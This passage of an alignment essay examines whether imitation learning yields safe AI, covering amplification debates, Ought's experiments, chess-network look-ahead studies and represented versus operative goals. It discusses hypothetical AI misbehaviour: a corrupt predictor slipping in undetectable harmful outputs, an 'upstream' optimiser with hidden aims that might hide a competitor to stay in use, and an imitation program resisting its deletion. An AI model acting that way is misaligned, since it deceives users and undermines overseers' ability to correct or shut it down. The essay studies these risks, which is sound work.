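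Christiano accepts that a system of well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search. But he says harmful aims come from specific optimisation pressures and don't appear just because people work together. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing any, and repeat. He sees the disagreement as partly about whether people can divide thinking into small pieces, and wants to settle it with experiments.

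The objection about inexact copies concerns what Yudkowsky calls "X-and-only-X". Suppose a designer trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether a program solves the cube, but much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as use the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer would not add a hidden transmitter, so exact imitation avoids the problem. Whether an inexact copy avoids it depends on the kind of error. A slightly less clever but otherwise similar copy is probably safe, whereas one that only has to fool a human judge could add anything the judge can't detect.

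Yudkowsky illustrates how hard it might be to catch such additions with the example of a large bureaucracy that sends a quadrillion messages. A corrupt predictor gives a harmful alternative a probability of one in a million at each of a billion vulnerable points, which would put about 1,000 harmful messages into every run. Each comparison with a real person's behaviour provides only about a millionth of a nat of evidence against the corrupt predictor. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about 7 million comparisons, each requiring a day of a person's thought. Yudkowsky doubles this to 14 million to allow for predictors that gain an advantage by lucky guesses. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons for each bad predictor, but he didn't provide such a method.

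Yudkowsky also argues that imitating a person exactly at a task takes more ability than doing the task. A program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar couldn't tell from his. A system that can copy people exactly might therefore already be a dangerous superintelligence, and its designers would have to make it safe before amplification could begin.

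Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible and says he doesn't rely on it. He wants copies that may "mess up all over the place" but never search for harmful results. On this view, a copy can lack some of the person's goodness as long as it is a corrigible assistant, meaning one that accepts correction and helps people correct it, and is competent enough to be useful without causing a catastrophe.

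In one thought experiment that supports this reply, people work as assistants to aliens. We would misunderstand many details of the aliens' lives, but if we were trying our hardest to help, we could probably recognise the few things that would wipe them out and avoid doing them. The reply is persuasive about honest mistakes of this kind, but less so about the corrupt predictor, which isn't trying to help. Christiano hoped that a smarter overseer with some insight into the model's thinking could detect that kind of failure, and said he would largely give up on the approach if Yudkowsky convinced him this was impossible.

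Under this reply, imitation also loses part of its appeal. An exact copy of a person is as safe as that person, but designers must preserve corrigibility each time they distil a person with AI help into a new model.

### Experiments on splitting up the work

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the loop on five puzzles whose answers a computer can check. In one, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to compute where an item ends up after many shuffles. To find the result of 12 shuffles, it can find the result of 6 and then apply 6 more. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

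The models learned to solve the puzzles almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle. This is good evidence that the loop can be stable and that learning to split a task can take far fewer examples than learning to do it.

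A fixed program took the person's place in all five puzzles so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up real tasks. Each puzzle also had one correct answer, so the process had no value judgements to preserve or lose. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* described the idea as being in its very early stages.

Ought's experiments used people in place of the models. Ought (2018) held seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 participants answered reading-comprehension questions from a US college-entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each small step. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least an hour or two, so the group finished only a few. In a separate experiment, participants worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. After 281 attempts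 at 40 puzzles, they had solved 4. Some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, so splitting up the work may not explain every failure. Ought concluded that the approach seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

Switching to evaluation did not solve the problem of size. In Ought's 2019 experiments, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could ask follow-up questions, and each one created a similar problem for another judge. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 people, and had no final answer after more than two months. Ought said it hadn't yet shown that the method worked reliably.

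Ought (2020) simplified the task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert picked quotations to rebut it. Judges then each assessed one step without seeing the other steps, and a claim passed only if every step did. The final analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, and 2,722 judgements.

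| | Two-level arguments, best settings | Two-level arguments, middling settings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted claims that were true | 91% | 60% |
| Share of true claims accepted | 42% | 50% |
| Share of all claims judged correctly | 69% | 59% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. After seeing the results, Ought chose the best settings for combining different judges' ratings and for how high the combined rating had to be for a step to pass. The second column shows how much these settings mattered. One-level arguments reached 65% at their own best settings, and the data don't show whether the extra level helped.

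The errors are more informative than the totals. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. Judges missed that the reviewer was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation stated what was missing. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry, because each supporting claim looked reasonable and the judge who had to combine them had never read the review.

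The experiments involved no machine learning, as Owain Evans noted when he announced the 2020 results. Ought's language models were far from being able to do the participants' work. In 2019, its version of GPT-2 split up numerical estimation questions the way people did only 15% of the time. Today's models are much more capable, so the results are weak evidence of how well a tree of modern models would perform. They are also weak evidence on whether a system built from good parts would itself be good, since a good score required only correct answers about reviews.

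### The same loop without the person

Developers can amplify a model without a person by giving it more time or more attempts. Suppose a model chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time. If it answers nine times and its errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 73% of the time. The developer can then train the model to give the majority answer on its first attempt. This has the same structure as amplification and distillation, but no person splits the question or decides how to combine the answers.

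Training on the model's majority answer also doesn't protect against errors that the model usually makes. On questions where the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 27% of the time, so training on it makes the model worse. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a Go program that learns from its own longer deliberation. Without information about who won, the program can only move towards whatever conclusions its deliberation reaches. In Christiano's loop, the person is supposed to supply the standard of correctness that these methods lack.

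*On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) replaces the demonstrator more directly. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model supplies the corrections that a person supplies in DAgger. Gwern's *‘imitation learning’ directory* labels the paper as DAgger for language models.

Whether such a student still imitates people depends on its teacher. If the teacher learned only to predict human writing and then had longer to think, the student is copying something like a person with more time, although nobody checked that the extra thinking resembled a person's. If the developer keeps only the teacher's answers that pass an automatic test, the test selects among humanlike answers, much as a quantilizer's proxy does. If the teacher learned its skill from rewards, the student can pick up the results of that training by imitation alone, even though its own objective contains no reward.

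## Whether copying a planner requires planning

Suppose Ann books an evening flight because she foresees that the morning train would make her late for a nine o'clock meeting. A program trained to copy her has no goal in its training objective, but to predict the booking it may have to work out what she worked out. If so, a designer who chose imitation to avoid building a planner would get one anyway. The argument has three premises:

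1. What Ann does depends on what she wants and on what she expects each option to lead to.
2. A program that predicts her well in new situations must respond to changes in either of these as she would.
3. A program of limited size can do that only by computing something like her plan.

The conclusion is that a good copy contains an internal planner. This concerns only what the copy can do, so whether Ann's goals would steer the copy remains open.

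People don't always act for the sake of results they foresee. If Ann flies to her Monday meeting out of habit, a program can predict this from the day of the week. But if the airport closes, a program that has learned only that she flies on Mondays will try to book a flight that doesn't exist, while Ann will take a train on Sunday night. The argument that copying a planner requires planning therefore applies to the part of her behaviour that she would change if she expected different results. How large that part is depends on the person and the task.

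### Two doors

An example shows why a good predictor has to keep track of goals. A walker enters a hall with one door on the left and one on the right, and she is equally likely to be heading for either. At each step she moves towards her chosen door with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

A step to the left is four times as likely if she has chosen the left door (0.8/0.2 = 4). After three steps left, the odds are 4³ = 64 to 1 that she is heading there. The probability that her next step is also to the left is

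(64/65) × 0.8 + (1/65) × 0.2 = 0.79.

People in this hall step left half the time, so an imitator that ignored goals would assign a probability of 0.5 to a left step. Its expected log loss on the next step would be 0.69 nats. The imitator that infers her goal has an expected loss of 0.51 nats, close to the 0.50 it would have if it were told her door.

However, the better imitator doesn't need anything that we would call a goal. It can subtract the number of right steps from the number of left steps, call the result *d*, and predict a left step with probability

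(0.8 × 4^d + 0.2) / (4^d + 1).

This count contains all the information about her goal that her steps provide. The imitator needs to track something that varies with her goal, but in this hall a running total is enough.

Now suppose that after her third step she meets a barrier, and the only way round it to the left door begins with a step to the right. Whichever door she has chosen, she will now step right with probability 0.8. The counting rule still predicts a left step with probability 0.79, so its expected loss rises to 1.30 nats, nearly twice that of the imitator that ignores goals. An imitator that combined her likely destination with the layout of the hall would have an expected loss of 0.50 nats.

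Training could add a rule for one barrier, but other layouts would need other rules. With enough layouts, storing a rule for each takes more space than storing a map, a guess about the demonstrator's destination and a method for finding routes. This is the main reason to expect planning from a system that only learns to predict.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The argument can still fail at its last step, because a system could respond exactly as a planner would without computing a plan. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that a person could type in an hour and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the whole conversation so far, picks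 one at random and types its next line. The programmers could choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. The same reasoning applies to planning. A program that looked up what Ann would do in a table of every possible history would book her the Sunday train when the airport closed, without comparing trains with planes. So a system's behaviour, even in every possible situation, doesn't prove that it is planning.

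Block's machine converses by looking up its replies in a table, but somebody still had to do the planning. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The grandmasters do the thinking behind Jones's brilliant chess, just as the programmers did the thinking behind the machine's replies before the conversation began.

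*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows this. If that is right, Block has not found a case where the behaviour is the same and only the processing differs. A weaker example is enough for imitation, though, because a designer can test a copy only on a limited range of behaviour, and a large enough table could match Ann throughout that range.

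Block describes another machine, which predicts what a person will type by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. This machine needs no table of conversations, and Block thinks it wouldn't be intelligent either. This example is a weaker objection to the claim about planning. If the machine simulated Ann choosing between the train and the plane, the simulation would include her comparing them, so it would contain something like her plan even though the computer was only solving equations.

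The table's main weakness is its size. Block considers an objection that assumes about 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. But feasibility matters to an argument about which systems training will produce.

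Even simple tasks need large tables. If a walker can move in four directions, the number of possible histories after 20 steps is

4²⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion.

At one byte each, the table's roughly 1.1 trillion entries would fit on an ordinary disk. But a person who took one second to say what she would do after each history would need about 35,000 years to fill it in. After 40 steps there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ histories, which no disk could hold.

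A table can be much smaller if many histories call for the same action. On an open grid, the walker can be in only 441 places after 20 steps, so if her next step depends only on where she is, the table needs only 441 entries for that step. But if her step also depended on which of 50 streets were open, the table would need up to 441 × 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 5 × 10¹⁷. A table is therefore practical even for a long task, unless too many different circumstances would change what the person does.

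A model of limited size that handles many new circumstances well probably isn't using a table. But this doesn't show that it is searching through possible plans, because other methods are more flexible than a table and take less computation than search.

### Searching, judging and remembering

A chess player may begin with a memorised opening, which is a stored sequence. Later she may see at once that her knight belongs in the centre. This is a learned shortcut, because she relies on her experience of many games instead of working out what would happen. In a complicated position she may use explicit search, in which she considers possible moves, follows their results and compares them. For example, she may think, "If I take the pawn, he takes my knight, and then I can give checkmate."

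A chess player can arrive at the same move by replaying a stored sequence, searching ahead explicitly, or using a learned shortcut, so a single move doesn't reveal which method she used. A better test is to change something that matters only several moves later, such as the position of a distant rook. If she is replaying a stored sequence, she will continue it regardless. If she is searching, she will adjust if her search reaches far enough ahead to find the difference. If she is using a shortcut, she will adjust only if training has taught her what a rook on that square usually means.

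Shortcuts make it harder to define an internal planner. A network that estimates the chance of winning after each possible move compares actions by their predicted results, even if it never works out a sequence of moves. For the argument about imitation, it matters how closely a network can copy a planner using such shortcuts before it needs to look ahead.

### Networks that copied chess engines

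Chess is a good place to study this, because chess engines (programs that play chess) search explicitly and researchers can train networks to copy them. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, not the moves people had played. To choose a move, a simple program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate.

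The network played fast chess at grandmaster level against people on the website Lichess, without any explicit search. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Stockfish itself solved 99.8% and clearly beat the network in a tournament.

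The researchers also trained small networks by plain behavioural cloning, to predict only Stockfish's preferred move. These solved 65.7% of the puzzles, while networks of the same size trained on estimates for every move solved 83.3%. Further tests suggested that the gap came mostly from the amount of data, since each position gives one preferred move but about 30 estimates.

The results don't show what the network does internally. One clue is that networks with more layers, and so more steps of computation, generally did better even with the same number of parameters. Networks with 2 layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, and those with 16 layers solved 81.3%. Ruoss and colleagues note that deeper networks might do something like the repeated steps of a search. But the trend was uneven. Networks with 4 layers solved only 40.5%, and going from 16 to 32 layers didn't help.

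But a weakness in the network's play suggests that it could copy most of an engine's judgements without having a lasting plan. When it was winning easily, it sometimes switched between different ways to win without completing any of them, whereas a person with a plan would normally carry on with it. The training data contributed to this by giving every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, no matter how many moves it took. The network also couldn't see its own earlier moves. The researchers added a rule that let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

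Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a different network. Leela Chess Zero is an engine that combines a neural network with explicit search, and they studied the network alone. It had learned by predicting the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela. It was therefore an imitation learner, but its demonstrator was a search program. (The same network also learned to predict who would win each game, so its training wasn't purely imitation.)

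Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network could solve and a weaker network couldn't. In each one, the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player moves again. They wanted to know whether Leela's network used information about the player's second move when it chose the first.

The researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's internal activity on the changed board. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its activity for one square with the activity recorded for that square from the changed board. If the replacement made the correct first move much less likely, the network had been using information held at that square.

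Replacing the activity in a middle layer at the square where the player's later move would land would, on average, lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. Measured in log odds, the largest effect from any unrelated square averaged less than a third of this. A simple decoder trained to read the later move from the network's activity was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

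This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues note that they chose unusually difficult positions and studied only one line of play in each, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this in 609 puzzles with alternative lines, and found that disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found signs that the network considers moves up to the seventh in a sequence, although a decoder could identify the seventh only with low accuracy. The network's methods varied a lot with the type of position, which suggests that they are less uniform than those of a standard search program.

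A network can also look ahead correctly and then play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the middle layers found the winning move but the final output was different. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working. In 97% of them, the winning move scored higher in the network's own forecast than the move it chose.

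The final layers seemed to favour safe moves over risky ones. More than half of the forgotten puzzles in a general collection involved a sacrifice, compared with about a quarter of the solved ones. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to reduce its preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The search that the network learned to copy would almost always have chosen the winning move in these puzzles. The network had therefore learned to look ahead, but its apparent preference for safe moves kept it from copying the search exactly.

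These studies support the argument from capacity. Training a network to predict the results of search can make it look ahead, even though nobody programmed it to. But in each case the demonstrator was an engine that considers many more moves than a person does, and looking ahead may help more in chess than in most tasks.

### Networks that copied people

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a chess network with a design based on Leela's but trained on games between people. Each of its nine versions was trained on players in a different range of ability. Maia matched the human player's move between 46% and just over 52% of the time, without any explicit search.

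Stockfish and Leela matched people less often. The researchers also tried limiting how far ahead Stockfish could search, a common way to make an engine play at a human level, but this didn't make it resemble weaker players. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than weaker versions did. So a planner with the right goal and roughly the right strength can still be a poor copy. To predict a particular player, a system needs to reproduce her oversights as well as her good moves.

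Later networks have done somewhat better. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compared several on about 884,000 positions from fast human games:

| Network | Explicit search when predicting | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | No | 57.1% |

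Adding search to Allie improved its predictions by only 0.2 percentage points, and Maia-3 did better without it. Learning one person's habits may help more. According to *Matilda* (2026), training Maia further on one player's games improved its predictions for that player by 4 to 5 points, although this took at least 5,000 games.

These figures support only limited conclusions. Players in fast games often have no time to calculate, and many of their moves are obvious. If only one position in 50 required careful calculation, a network that always failed there would lose at most 2 percentage points. A copy could therefore score well on average and still fail in the positions where planning matters most. Maia-3 might also look ahead internally, as Leela's network does, which could explain why explicit search adds so little.

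Some evidence suggests that the history of a game helps to predict people's moves, as the steps towards the two doors did. In principle, an ideal player needs only the current state of the game, but Monroe and colleagues point out that people form plans, which their earlier moves can reveal. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that matched 47.6% of human moves when given only the position and 55.2% when also given the history and information about time. Some of this improvement may come from signs that a player is short of time or tends to make certain mistakes, so it doesn't show that the network had inferred the player's plan.

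The studies of look-ahead described above all examined Leela. A similar study of Maia-3 would test more directly whether copying people leads to planning. Researchers could use puzzles that strong players solve by calculating and weak players get wrong, and check whether Maia-3 looks ahead more when it is set to copy a strong player.

Language models provide another kind of evidence. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending with "grab it", the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found that it had already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it wrote the first word of the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

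The model was therefore choosing an ending and writing towards it, at least in these cases. But it had received further training after learning to predict human writing, so the experiment can't show that imitation alone produced the planning. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is also much simpler than arranging a business trip.

A language model may be able to do part of its planning in the text it writes, rather than all of it in its internal processing. If it learned from people who write down their reasoning, it can list Ann's options, note the problem with each and read its notes before choosing. Each sentence is only a prediction of what a person would write next, but the whole process compares actions by their results. People could then read the part of the planning that is in the text.

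### What general agents must know

Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent that is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They define an agent as a policy that receives a goal and then chooses actions to achieve it. An agent is "good enough" if its chance of success is within a set amount of the best possible.

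The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose an agent knows how often a faulty lock opens, and an observer wants to find out. The observer offers the agent a choice of two goals for the next 100 attempts, that the lock opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. The agent's first action must show which goal it chose. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the observer repeats the offer with different values of *k* and the agent switches goals when *k* is about 30, the lock probably opens about 30% of the time.

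The model recovered from an agent can be more precise if the agent can achieve deeper goals, which need more planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) restates the original result for a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent can achieve all goals up to depth *n*, the error in the recovered model is at most proportional to 1/√*n*. Going from depth 100 to depth 10,000 would reduce this bound by a factor of ten. The paper also extends the result to environments that the agent can see only partly, to policies with some randomness, and to less general agents.

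The theorem doesn't settle the matter for imitation, because an ordinary imitation learner doesn't receive goals, even if it is a good copy of a person and therefore a fairly general agent. A copy of Ann books the trips that Ann would book, but nobody can ask it to find the cheapest way to reach each of 100 other destinations. The theorem would apply more naturally to a language model that could imitate people with any goal a user named, provided that its plans worked and weren't merely plausible.

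The word "contain" is also weak here, since the theorem shows only that an observer could work out how the environment behaves from the agent's policy. It doesn't show that the agent stores this information in a separate model or consults it when making a choice. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out Block's machine, because a vast table of correct actions for every goal and situation would satisfy it. An observer could query such a table about the lock in the same way.

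A world model differs from a planner because planning also requires a way to generate possible actions and compare their results. A weather forecast, for example, predicts what will happen without choosing anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and models that generate video.

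Finally, an exact copy of a person would reveal her beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. Suppose an observer could give a copy of Ann different travel goals and study its bookings. If Ann wrongly believed that the first train was always late, the copy would avoid that train whenever it had to arrive on time. The observer would then recover her mistaken model of the world, in which the train was always late.

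## Representing a person's goals and having goals

A good copy of Ann may have to contain something that plans, but a system can work out what she wants without wanting it. A detective can use the fact that a butler needs money to guess where the butler will go next, without coming to need money himself.

A represented goal is one that a system encodes in order to predict someone, as a detective might consider a butler's need for money to predict what he will do. An operative goal steers the system's own outputs across situations, as the wish to solve the case steers the detective's actions. Imitation learning was supposed to keep values in the person and out of the AI. But if an AI trained to imitate Ann has operative goals, it has values too, even if they match hers.

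### Telling the two apart

One check is to give the system a task that involves nobody with the goal and see whether the goal still affects what it does. The description of a pretrained language model as a mixture of possible writers makes this fairly precise. If P(c | s) is the weight the model gives to writer *c* after text *s*, the probability of its next action *a* is

π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) π_c(a | s), summed over all writers *c*.

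A goal that a model only represents can affect its output only through the writers who have that goal. If those writers have a combined weight of *W*, giving them different goals would change the probability of any action by at most *W*. Suppose a model is continuing a recipe and gives a weight of 1 in 100,000 to writers who want to poison a guest. Their goal can then account for poison in at most one recipe in 100,000. If the model suggested poison in one recipe in 100, something other than predicting poisoners would be influencing its output. Researchers can't read these weights directly from a real network, so they have to look for large effects where *W* ought to be tiny.

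Another check is whether the goal persists when the topic, format or user changes. Habits can persist too, as a writer's favourite adjective does. It therefore helps to put an obstacle in the agent's way and see whether it looks for another route, which it would do for a goal but not out of habit.

To test whether a system has a goal or only represents a character's goal, the obstacle has to block the system and not only the character. If a murderer in a novel finds the door locked and climbs through a window, this shows only that the novelist knows how murderers behave. A better test is for a publisher to ask the novelist to take the murder out. If she had the murderer's goal herself, she would look for some other way to get the victim killed.

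### A novelist, an actor and a copied brain

A novelist writing about a murderer represents his goal but doesn't have it. She keeps careful track of it while she writes his scenes, but it doesn't affect her shopping, it disappears when she turns to another character, and she can drop it if the publisher objects. She does have the goal of finishing the book. That goal lasts from chapter to chapter, and if her computer breaks she will write by hand.

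An actor playing a drunk behaves much like his character. He slurs his words, staggers and reaches for the bottle. But his goal is to give a convincing performance, not to get the whisky his character wants. He has to remember his lines and stop before the edge of the stage, and real drunkenness would make both harder. If somebody filled the bottle with real whisky, he would probably stop drinking, even though his character would be delighted.

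Suppose a computer reproduces Ann's whole brain, neuron by neuron, and controls her email account. It does what she would do, through the same process she would go through. It wants to get home to her baby whatever else it is doing, and if the airport closes, it looks for a train. The emulation has Ann's values, and nobody inside it is producing her behaviour for some further purpose. Accurate copying can therefore be enough to give a system someone's values.

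A trained imitation learner could resemble the actor or the emulation, and a good match with Ann's records isn't enough to tell which. If the program only copies Ann, the first check is also hard to apply, because the program is always predicting someone with Ann's goals.

The program that imitates Ann also has her bank card, so when it predicts that she would buy a ticket, the airline charges her for one. By contrast, no shop makes a sale when a murderer in a novel buys poison. As long as the program stays in role, a goal that it merely represents can have the same effects as a goal of its own. The difference would appear only when something took the program out of that role.

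### Planning to imitate, or planning because Ann plans

In 2022 Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In the discussion of that post, Christiano distinguished between optimisers upstream and downstream of the imitation. An upstream optimiser imitates as a means to an aim of its own, while a downstream optimiser plans because the person it copies plans.

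Suppose Ann's flight is cancelled and two booking programs both choose the Sunday train. The upstream program might have the goal of staying in use. It predicts that Ann would take the train, and books it because people stop using programs that book the wrong trips. The downstream program compares the train with a later flight by Ann's standards and finds the train better.

The upstream program has its own values. Nobody chose them, and training required only that they lead to good imitation in the situations it covered. The downstream program has Ann's values, plus any copying errors. If a program could stay in use by hiding a more efficient competitor from Ann, the upstream program would have a reason to do so, but the downstream program would have a reason only if Ann's own goals gave it one.

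Upstream and downstream planners may also differ in ability. A downstream planner should plan about as well as Ann, whereas an upstream planner has to be clever enough to understand her.

Christiano thought that the language models of 2022 planned mostly because they were imitating people who plan, rather than because planning helped them predict text. He observed that it was much easier to get models to solve a problem by having them imitate a person working through the steps than by making the solution necessary for prediction. For example, a model that reads "8,633 = 89 × 97" from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. The writer may have had an easier task, starting with the two factors and multiplying them. Christiano expected most real systems to be messier than either extreme.

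One participant in the discussion argued that upstream optimisers should appear eventually. An exact model of a brain takes a lot of information to describe, so a learner that favours simple explanations gives it a low starting weight. A shorter program might model how evolution and culture shaped people and derive their behaviour from that. The participant thought that reasoning this sophisticated could not be fully separated from pursuing goals, so the program would be an agent. But the participant found it very believable that the models of the time had not reached that point, and could not name a milestone that would show when they had.

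Another participant replied that such a program would need a lot of computation every time it ran. If training favours fast programs over short ones, it may never produce this one. Others doubted that training favours speed, as long as the program fits inside the network. The wider dispute probably depends mainly on this question, which the discussion did not resolve.

Another, simpler objection was that a system which imitates an optimiser is still an optimiser. This is true, so a downstream planner is not automatically harmless. But if we know Ann's values, we can predict much of what a downstream planner will try to do, and almost nothing of what an upstream planner will try to do.

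### The actor argument

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for an upstream optimiser compares a language model to an actress. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, from the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a version of this argument. A language model learns to write like an enormous number of people and to switch between them on request. It can't become all of them, so the process that switches between them must differ from each person it imitates. Training shapes that process to predict well, whether or not this makes it kind.

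To predict how an angry person will behave, a model must represent that person's anger in detail. If the model were itself angry, it would be worse at predicting unrelated text, such as a knitting pattern. So when a model writes like a kind person, this shows that it can predict kind people, but tells us very little about the model's own goals.

The argument also relies on how much a language model's network differs from a brain. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a network of the same design as our language models on their own internet. If that network would think more like our models than like the aliens, the design and the training method matter more than whose writing a network learns from. The essay also leaves open the possibility that all sufficiently capable minds work in similar ways.

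*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents the argument and a reply in a fictional dialogue. Doomimir says that predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. Simplicia asks why the same reasoning doesn't imply that a system can predict answers to modular arithmetic problems without doing modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic works like a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A model that reliably gets new sums right must be computing them somehow.

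Copying someone's plans may likewise require planning, but the person's goal can be an input to the calculation, just as nine and five are inputs to a sum. A model of many people needs to be able to plan for any of their goals, which is a reason not to build one particular goal into it. Simplicia's claim about planning and Doomimir's claim about values may therefore both be right.

The actor argument is weaker for a program that copies one known person. If every record comes from Ann, her goals hardly vary, and training does little to make the program keep them separate from the rest of what it does, so it might build them in. In practice, one person's records are few, and a designer would probably start with a model of many people and train it further on Ann. That program could still represent Ann's goals without having them, as an actress does with her character's.

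The argument also has to show that the actress wants something. A human actor has aims because he was a person with needs before he learned to act, but a network that has only ever learned to predict may have nothing comparable. Because the network must play many parts, no single part is the whole system, but the rest of the system could be a predictor without any aims.

Yudkowsky separately argues that we should expect an upstream optimiser because human words reveal too little of human thought for a system to copy the thinking directly. A mathematician may write "by symmetry, we need only consider one case" and leave out the hour she spent trying other approaches. A system that copies only the visible steps will lack whatever produced them. If it becomes clever enough to work out the missing steps, it is using its own intelligence rather than copying her thinking.

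Christiano considered it plausible but far from obvious that imitating human thought would be competitive by the time AI transforms the economy. He thought progress in language models had moved the chance closer to 50%. Newer systems don't settle the question because, although they write out long chains of reasoning in more or less human words, their developers also trained them with rewards.

### Characters without an actor

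In *Simulators*, an essay from September 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model like GPT is a simulator, which continues a text much as the laws of physics continue the motion of a planet. On this view, only the characters in the text have goals. As the Astral Codex Ten post *janus simulators* recounts, janus distinguished simulators from the kinds of AI that earlier researchers had imagined: agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out commands and oracles that answer questions.

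Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who describe chatbots as playing roles, give the example of a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object in a game of twenty questions. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all of its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A human player would normally have one object in mind throughout, but the chatbot was only keeping its answers consistent with some object. An operative goal would have to be more stable than the chatbot's choice of object.

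In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that human-like agency in AI could reproduce and amplify harmful human tendencies. People deceive each other for their own advantage, and they want to stay alive. In a system with superhuman abilities, even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous. This argument doesn't depend on the model having hidden goals of its own. It applies to downstream planners, and it gets stronger as the imitation becomes more accurate, because the person being imitated wants to live.

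If models are simulators, a model that imitates many people will act to preserve itself only while it is imitating someone who would do the same. This gives some protection against self-preservation if the model keeps changing roles, but not if it always imitates the same person.

Suppose this program reads a message saying that the company will delete it on Friday. Ann's records contain nothing similar. The program might predict how Ann would react to news that someone planned to kill her, and would then try to stop the company. Or it might predict what Ann would do if she were operating the program by remote control. She would probably be mildly annoyed and look for another program. Both predictions fit her records. Even if the designers copied Ann's drives perfectly, whether the program tries to preserve itself could therefore depend on how they describe its situation.

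Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than pursue goals in it. It would represent human goals as facts about people, without adopting those goals. The researchers also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents.

### The assistant as a selected character

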